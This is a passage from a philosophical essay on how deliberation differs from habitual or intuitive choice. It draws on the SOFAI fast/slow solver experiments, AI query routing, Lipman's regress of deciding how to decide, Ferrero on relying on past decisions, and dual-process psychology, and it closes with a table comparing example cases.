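SOFAI took less than a third of the slow solver's time and found better routes. With a fast solver that always moved at random, it saved only about 12% of the time and its routes were very slightly worse. With most of the better fast solvers, it relied mainly on the slow solver at first, then used the fast one more as experience built up. Ines similarly compared drinks for a fortnight before settling on flat whites. When the researchers set SOFAI to be as careful as possible, it used the slow solver for 34% of moves instead of 22%, and violations fell from 1.75 per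 route to 0.94.

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues conclude that combining the two solvers gives better decisions for less effort. Their results support the saving in time better than the gain in quality. In another set of runs, with three forbidden kinds of move instead of four, the slow solver alone averaged −40 points. SOFAI, at its usual setting, scored between −104 and −430 with four of the five fast solvers and −38 with the fifth. The slow solver also had an advantage unrelated to slow thinking, because its two scores came from a learning program that the researchers had run on the grids. The experiment therefore compares solvers that differ in information as well as speed.

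### Strategic reflectivism

In *Strategic Reflectivism In Intelligent Systems*, Nick Byrd (2025) argues that one key to intelligence, in both humans and artificial systems, is switching between intuitive and reflective inference according to the system's goals. He calls this view strategic reflectivism, and it treats neither kind of inference as better in general.

Byrd's case builds on his earlier paper about people, *Bounded reflectivism and epistemic identity* (2022), which argued that reflection can improve judgement but only within limits, partly because people may use it to defend beliefs tied to their religion or politics. In Russell and Wefald's formula, thinking can use resources worth more than its benefit, but the expected benefit before subtracting those resources is never negative, because an agent that learns something can always stick with its first choice. That assumes the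 agent's thinking brings its beliefs closer to the truth on average. Somebody who reflects only to find better arguments for what she already believes may end up worse off even if the thinking uses no resources, so she has a reason not to reflect that the formula leaves out.

Byrd's example from AI is the automatic routing of queries. In *Upon Reflection, Ep. 16*, he says that in late 2025 companies such as OpenAI began to let their systems determine which model suited a task and whether to answer a user's prompt "fast" or "slow". This is a clear case of switching, but a slow answer isn't necessarily reflective. Byrd himself regards the size of a model and the length of its written reasoning as superficial signs of reflection.

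*ReFlect* (2026) suggests that the switch can be simple. It describes two versions of a program that manages how a language model works through long problems. The elaborate version tracked the model's assumptions, could return to earlier points and switched between modes of reasoning, but it did not help a model with 70 billion parameters. The improvement came from the light version, which used fixed rules to send each problem to a suitable tool based on the problem's form. This is only one system, but it is evidence against the idea that deciding how to think must be sophisticated.

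*R2-Router* (2026) chooses how much work to do as well as which model should do it. Ordinary routers assign each model a single fixed cost, so they often reject a powerful model as too expensive. R2-Router also sets the length of the answer by telling the model how many words to use, so it can get a short answer from a strong model.

### Deciding how to decide

The robot at the kiosk had to work out whether thinking about flavours was worth the delay. Working that out also took thought, and the robot could first have asked whether *that* thought was worth the delay. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* sets out this regress with the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. Her options include both the sums she could save and the ways she could deliberate before settling on one. She could then think about which way of deliberating to use, and about how to think about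 that, and so on without end.

The economist Barton Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*..., proposed a mathematical answer. He imagines an agent who can take $100 or bet on a 500-digit number, where the bet pays $200 if the number isn't prime and nothing if it is. She can see the number, so in a sense she has all the information she needs, but she doesn't know whether it is prime. She could try to compute this, or buy a book of algorithms that would help.

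Her estimate of what computing is worth depends on what she already believes. If she thinks someone picked the number at random, the chance that it is prime is about 1 in 1,150. She should gamble, and knowing the answer would save her $100 in one case out of 1,150, which is worth about 9 cents. If she thinks the chance is one half, both options are worth $100 on average, and knowing the answer would raise this to $150. So she needs some estimate of the chance before she can decide whether to compute, and she could also spend time improving that estimate.

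Lipman adds each new way of reducing the agent's uncertainty to her list of options, then adds her uncertainty about those ways, and repeats. He proves that if the process goes on long enough, in general beyond any ordinary infinite sequence, it reaches a list that already contains every way of improving on it. The agent can then take the option that seems best to her. The economist goes through this sequence, not the agent, so the result shows that a theory of limited agents can be consistent but doesn't tell a robot where to start. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* also objects that the problem at the end of the sequence looks nothing like one that a real agent with limited time faces.

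A simpler reply is that the agent must start with an unexamined routine, or it would never act. Batali had already accepted this for his program. Schut and Wooldridge's agent compares two numbers without first deciding whether to compare them, and SOFAI's module always starts with the same quick check.

The agent can still examine such a routine at another time. Between tasks, SOFAI goes back over old routes, works out how the slow solver alone would have done, and adjusts how readily it calls that solver. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent could make its override harder to trigger if it noticed it was wasting time, and easier if it noticed missed opportunities. These reviews also need a trigger, which in the end will be another routine.

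This explains how an agent can begin to act, but not why it would be rational to stop where it does. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, takes the regress to raise the second question. A robot that thought for an hour about every ice cream might also be following an unexamined routine, and it would be a bad one. Bratman answers that a habit of reconsidering is reasonable if its overall consequences are good enough. A critic can reply that somebody must judge those consequences, and that if the robot does so, it will rely on yet another routine.

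The critic is right that no agent can check everything it relies on, but rationality does not seem to require this. Ines stopped at the kiosk to think about her promise without first considering whether thinking was worthwhile, and that did not make her any less reasonable.

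## Cases that fit neither class cleanly

People often act reasonably without stopping to think, as Ines did when she began to weigh her promise at the kiosk. Such actions don't always look like following a routine. A vegetarian orders lentils without considering the lamb. A chess master glances at a position and sees the right move. A customer imagines how two ice creams would taste and takes the one that seems nicer. None of them reflects, so none deliberates by the definition used here, but "fixed routine" is an odd description of what they do.

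### A vegetarian who has settled the question

Farah gave up meat nine years ago, after a winter of reading about farming and arguing with her parents. When she eats out with Ines, she skips the meat dishes without considering them or recalling any principle about animals. She may have forgotten much of what she read. Her choice looks like Ines's choice of a flat white, except that Farah would say she had decided not to eat meat, whereas Ines would only say that she likes flat whites.

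Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, treats such a decision as delegated work, in which the later Farah uses the result of the earlier Farah's thinking. Ferrero borrows the term "exclusionary reason" from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, meaning a reason to disregard certain other reasons. A "protected reason" combines a reason to do something with an exclusionary reason to disregard other reasons that bear on it. Ferrero thinks a past decision normally gives the agent the strongest form of protected reason, which excludes everything except the decision itself.

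Suppose Farah is hungry, the lamb smells wonderful and the waiter recommends it. If she weighed her reasons, her concern for animals would have to outweigh all of this at every meal. On Ferrero's account, she never weighs the reasons for ordering lamb. In Horty's terms, her decision undercuts those reasons instead of rebutting them.

Farah may rely on her decision in this way only if four conditions hold:

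1. She was not irrational or weak-willed when she made it.
2. She is not in a better position to decide now than she was then.
3. She made it from the standpoint she has now, with the same basic cares and values.
4. She can reasonably expect that she would reach the same conclusion if she thought again under conditions as good as the original ones.

The second condition fails if Farah has since learned a great deal about farming that could change her mind, and the third fails if she has stopped caring about animals. The fourth doesn't depend on what she would decide when hungry at nine in the evening, when she might well persuade herself to eat the lamb. Ferrero argues that people need past decisions most when they are less able to think well than before.

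This differs from Nozick's method of resisting temptation, in which one lapse stands for many and so becomes worse. Ferrero calls such methods strategic. They add a new consideration, which could keep influencing Farah even if she came to think that eating meat was fine. A decision in Ferrero's sense adds nothing to the original case for or against meat, so she can set the decision aside once she doubts it was correct.

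Being a vegetarian is also a policy, and policies can require things that make little sense in a single case. Suppose Ines is about to throw away a sausage roll, and Farah could eat it without harming any animal. If Farah considered only this sausage roll, she might eat it. Ferrero allows that a policy can still justify refusing, because getting a few cases wrong may be worth not having to think about each one. But the policy doesn't explain why Farah should keep following it, and for that she relies on her past decision to adopt it.

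A new argument need not reopen the question either. A colleague might tell Farah that growing soya destroys forests, which she hadn't considered. She knew when she decided that she hadn't read everything, but reading more didn't seem worthwhile. In Ferrero's view, new considerations defeat a decision like this only if having them improves her position overall. That seems right for a remark over lunch, but a person could use the same reasoning to dismiss almost any new argument.

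Ferrero recognizes that an agent who always accepts her past decisions uncritically becomes an instrument of her past self. She has to stay alert to at least the most obvious signs that a decision was mistaken, and if someone properly challenges her, "because I decided to" is not enough. In *Receptivity and the Will* (2009), Edward Hinchman says that an agent should reopen deliberation if, and only if, the self that made the judgement is untrustworthy. Ferrero agrees that people trust their earlier selves but objects that this doesn't explain what makes an earlier self trustworthy. Ferrero intends his four conditions to explain this.

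At the restaurant, then, Farah chooses by following a rule that she doesn't examine at the time. She differs from someone with a mere habit in what she would do if one of the conditions failed, which an ordinary dinner wouldn't show. Ferrero presents his account as a standard for acting on past decisions, not as a description of how people actually think, and he says that many real decisions fall short of it. Farah may be one of the many people who would keep avoiding meat for years after their reasons had gone.

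### A chess master who sees the move at once

A chess master looks at the board and moves her bishop, pinning her opponent's knight, which can't move without exposing the king. She has never seen this exact position, so she has no past decision to rely on. She considers no other move and recalls no principle about pins.

The philosopher Peter Railton describes "fluent agency", in which competent people respond to reasons without first judging that they are reasons. A good driver slows down near a school, and a good host changes the subject when a guest looks upset. They may stop to think if something feels wrong, but their competence doesn't consist in thinking. Railton also points out that deliberation relies on the same fluency. When Ines weighed her promise, she didn't deliberate about which consideration should come to mind next.

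The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued in 2012 that acting for reasons can't depend on deliberation:

1. Deliberating is itself something people do voluntarily, and people do voluntary things for reasons.
2. Suppose that doing anything for a reason required deliberating about it.
3. Deliberating for a reason would then require deliberating about whether to deliberate, and so on without end.
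4. So there must be some process that lets people think and act for reasons without deliberation, and that is not itself voluntary.

This regress concerns what it takes to do anything for a reason, whereas the robot's regress concerned when to stop thinking. Arpaly and Schroeder add that once people accept such processes inside deliberation, they can recognise them everywhere else. They regard deliberation as a valuable tool for hard situations, but one that people need only occasionally.

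The regress argument counts against the claim that every reason must be backed by deliberation. Philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard hold the weaker view that an agent must recognise her reasons as reasons, because otherwise the action would not really be hers. If recognising a reason is a further mental act, the regress may start again. In *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, Schlosser looks for a middle position, on which acting for reasons involves taking something as a reason but not deliberating about it. In *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, Matthew Silverstein finds it promising to say that people can respond to a consideration as a reason without representing it as one. Silverstein thinks philosophers who say this must explain what a reason is in other terms.

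The master can say afterwards that she moved the bishop to pin the knight. She might be making this up, like the people who praised a face for earrings that the other woman was wearing. One could test her by setting up the position on another day with the king on a different square, so that the bishop move no longer pins anything. If the move doesn't occur to her this time, she was probably responding to the pin the first time, even if she never thought of the word "pin".

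Under the definitions used here, the master chooses, because something in her links features of the board to a move and she doesn't examine that link while it operates. The rule would be enormous and nobody could write it down, so "routine" is a strained word for it. If Arpaly and Schroeder are right, she can choose in this way and still act for reasons. In a tournament, she would probably also spend some minutes checking the move. If she asked whether her first impression was sound, she would then be deliberating, even if she played the same move.

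### A customer who imagines two flavours

Ines's sister has no rule for choosing ice cream. She hesitates between hazelnut and lemon, imagines a mouthful of each, finds the hazelnut more appealing and orders it.

Someone who chooses between two ice creams by imagining each and ordering the nicer one meets half the definition of deliberation. How an ice cream will taste is a reason to order it, and she has called that reason to mind and applied it to both options. But her decision isn't reflective, because she hasn't asked whether she can trust her imagination or why she wants something sweet. One could call her method a routine, much as earlier sections did with the route planner and the mammal in the maze. It is a strange routine, though, because she can't know which ice cream it will lead her to order until she has done the imagining.

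Several authors define deliberation so that she clearly deliberates. In *Deliberation Everywhere*, Oliver Sourbut counts as deliberation any process that generates candidate proposals, promotes or demotes them by some criterion, and turns the result into action. A reaction is the degenerate case with exactly one proposal, so there is nothing to compare. A thermostat reacts because it adjusts the heating without comparing alternatives. A climbing plant deliberates because it sends out shoots in several directions, tests them for light and support, and grows where it finds both. Natural selection, parliaments and foraging ant colonies also deliberate by this definition.

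If only one move occurs to the chess master, she is just reacting. Sourbut's examples suggest why she can still play so well. One step of gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks, is a reaction because it works out one promising change to the network and makes it. Natural selection compares the results of vast numbers of mostly useless mutations. Sourbut thinks gradient descent can do about as well with far fewer resources, because a good enough proposal makes up for having nothing to compare it with. The master's years of practice may have made her proposals good enough too.

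But it is often unclear how many proposals there are. Sourbut says that a parliament voting on a single motion has at least two, because it can also reject the motion. By the same reasoning, the master has two, since she could refuse to play the move she sees. Sourbut could answer that the members of parliament discuss rejecting the motion, while the master never thinks of refusing. The number may also depend on whether one looks at the whole system or its parts. An ant colony compares routes to food although no single ant needs to compare anything, and several moves may likewise compete in the master's brain before she is aware of one. Sourbut accepts that fitting such descriptions to real systems involves some arbitrary choices.

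Gary Drescher, an artificial intelligence theorist, draws a similar line, but his terms nearly reverse the ones used here. The philosopher Daniel Dennett explains them in *Pulling Our Own Strings*, an interview with Reason. A situation-action machine follows rules of the form "if in situation X, do A", like someone who follows a list in their wallet without knowing why. A choice machine works out what would happen under each option and selects one by how much it values the results. In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher imagines an agent with tasty fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. It moves towards the fruit because of what would happen if it moved each way.

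In Drescher's terms, Ines's sister is a choice machine, and Ines with her ice cream rule is a situation-action machine. The climbing plant deliberates by Sourbut's definition but isn't a choice machine by Drescher's, because it compares directions by growing in them rather than by predicting what it would find there. Neither distinction depends on reflection, which Dennett treats as a further ability. He says that someone who can't notice what they are doing and what it implies is less responsible than someone who can.

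Both lines also make comparison central, which may give it too much weight. *Beyond Rationalism* rejects the assumption that explaining an intentional action requires explaining why the agent took it instead of an alternative. The pin explains why the chess master moved her bishop, even if it doesn't explain why she didn't move a rook.

In 2020, a group of psychologists proposed an even less demanding account of deliberation. On their account, deliberating means attending to different aspects of a situation and to what they bring to mind, and its minimal effect is to hold back the dominant response, the one that is ready first. While the person waits, that response fades and others have time to emerge. Their model draws on experiments with three- and four-year-olds who tended to give a tempting wrong answer. The children made fewer mistakes if they had to wait a few seconds, even when a distracting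 task kept them from thinking while they waited.

The same psychologists had high-school and university students choose between a small sure payment and a larger risky one. People usually take more risks when the options are worded as losses than as gains. In three studies with a total of 175 people, some resolved to think carefully before each decision and others to respond spontaneously. Those who deliberated more were less swayed by the wording.

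If a study offers only a tempting option and a sensible one, any delay will make people look more sensible, whether or not they reasoned. Ines, too, might have ordered lemon at the kiosk simply because her urge for chocolate faded while she stood there. But a delay can't explain why she would have taken the chocolate if Farah had rung to release her from the promise, so what she was thinking about must have mattered.

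### Two kinds or two ends of a scale

Authors draw the line between deliberation and choosing in many different places, so perhaps the two differ only in degree. Psychologists have argued about this for decades because many of their theories divide thinking into a fast type and a slow type.

David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that the division between fast and slow thinking rests on features that nobody has shown to go together. Fast thinking is supposed to be unconscious, unintentional, effortless and hard to control, and slow thinking the opposite. Four yes-or-no features allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, but a theory of two types allows only two. Many familiar activities combine features from both types. A chess master, for example, is conscious of her move, intends it and could stop herself, yet it takes her hardly any effort.

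Gordon Pennycook and colleagues replied in the same year that leading defenders of the two types no longer claimed that all the features went together. On their view, slow thinking is defined by its need for working memory, the limited store in which people hold and handle information for a few seconds, and the other features only commonly accompany it. This answers the objection about combinations but makes it harder to defend a division into two kinds, because tasks vary in how much working memory they use. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer had argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, and can in principle follow the same ones.

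In a 2023 article, Wim De Neys argued against a different assumption, that some answers can come only from slow thinking. In experiments by him and others, people first answered a reasoning problem under time pressure while holding something else in memory, then answered it again without these constraints. Many of those who were right the second time had also been right the first time. De Neys suggests that several intuitions can compete, and that people start deliberating when none is clearly stronger than the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ines's sister had an intuition of strength 0.9 for hazelnut and one of 0.3 for lemon. She would order at once. If the strengths were 0.6 and 0.5, she would deliberate until one was clearly stronger. De Neys doubts that present evidence can show whether fast and slow thinking differ in kind or in degree, but his model doesn't depend on the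 answer.

Philosophers can argue for two kinds without relying on such experiments. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, proposes that actions differ in kind if they need different kinds of explanation. In his example, Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. Her liking lilies would be a reason to buy them, and so would her liking to be given any flowers, so something must determine which was *his* reason. Some philosophers say it is the belief he acts on. Others say it is whatever has to be true for the mechanism behind his action to work as it should. That could be her liking lilies, if similar gifts succeeded in the past when people liked the flowers. Philosophers usually treat these as rival theories of all purposive action, but Butterfill thinks each is right about some actions.

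Someone who sees the last bus about to leave and starts running has a purpose and good reasons to run, but may not be aware of those reasons as reasons. Butterfill calls such actions unreflective and contrasts them with actions people take partly because they find them reasonable. He argues that if there were only one kind of action, caring about reasons would make no difference to the simple things people do.

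That conclusion seems too quick. Caring about reasons might make the same kind of action steadier, or easier to correct, without producing a new kind. Butterfill's distinction also differs from the one between deliberating and choosing, because a person can be aware of her reasons without actively thinking about them. Farah skips the lamb without thinking about it, but she knows that she could explain why, so she probably acts for reasons in Butterfill's sense.

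### Four tests applied to every case

The accounts above suggest four questions to ask about any decision. The third comes from the experiments on whether rats stopped pressing a lever for spoiled food.

| Case | Does the agent compare options? | Does it consult a principle? | Does the act change when its result loses value? | Does the agent examine its own motives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines orders a flat white | No | No | Probably not at once | No |
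| Ines follows her ice cream rule | No | No | For lemon, not for pistachio | No |
| Ines takes one of the cans of soup | No | No | Yes, if she goes off soup | No |
| Ines thinks about Tom's expense claims | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Ines leaves the last scoop for Farah | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| The mammal looks for food or water | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A student analyses her liking for each jam | Yes | Not necessarily | Untested | Yes |
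| The robot decides whether to think longer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Farah skips the meat dishes | Only the meatless ones | Not any more | Not necessarily | No |
| The chess master moves her bishop | Not that she notices | No | Probably, after a slip or two | No |
| Ines's sister imagines two flavours | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The flat white gets a no, or close to it, on all four tests, and Tom's expense claims get a yes on all four. Most of the other cases are mixed. Four yes-or-no tests allow 16 patterns, and these eleven cases show at least five. Because the cases were hand-picked, they can't show how common each pattern is, but they support Melnikoff and Bargh's point that such features don't always occur together.

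The largest disagreement is over the mammal, the robot and Ines's sister. All three compare options and respond to what the results are worth, but none consults a principle or examines its motives. Anyone who takes comparison as the mark of deliberation, as Sourbut does, will say that all three deliberate, while anyone who requires reflection will say that none does. The second and last tests can give different answers for the student with the jams. She reflects when she asks herself why she likes each jam, but she may answer with nothing more general than "this one is lumpy".

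The test of lost value gives its strangest results when someone acts on principle. Suppose Ines hears from someone else that Farah has gone off chocolate. Farah hasn't released her from the promise, so Ines leaves the scoop anyway. A rat that carried on like this would be classed as acting from habit, yet Ines thought harder about this order than about any other she has made at the kiosk. Farah turning down a sausage roll that is about to be thrown away looks like a similar case.

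The result Ines cares about may well be having kept her word, and that may not have lost its value. But the test then works only if the experimenter already knows what the agent wants from the act. An experimenter can let a rat eat its fill and see whether it still wants the pellets, but would have to ask Ines what she wants, and would get the kind of answer that people also gave for jams they hadn't chosen.
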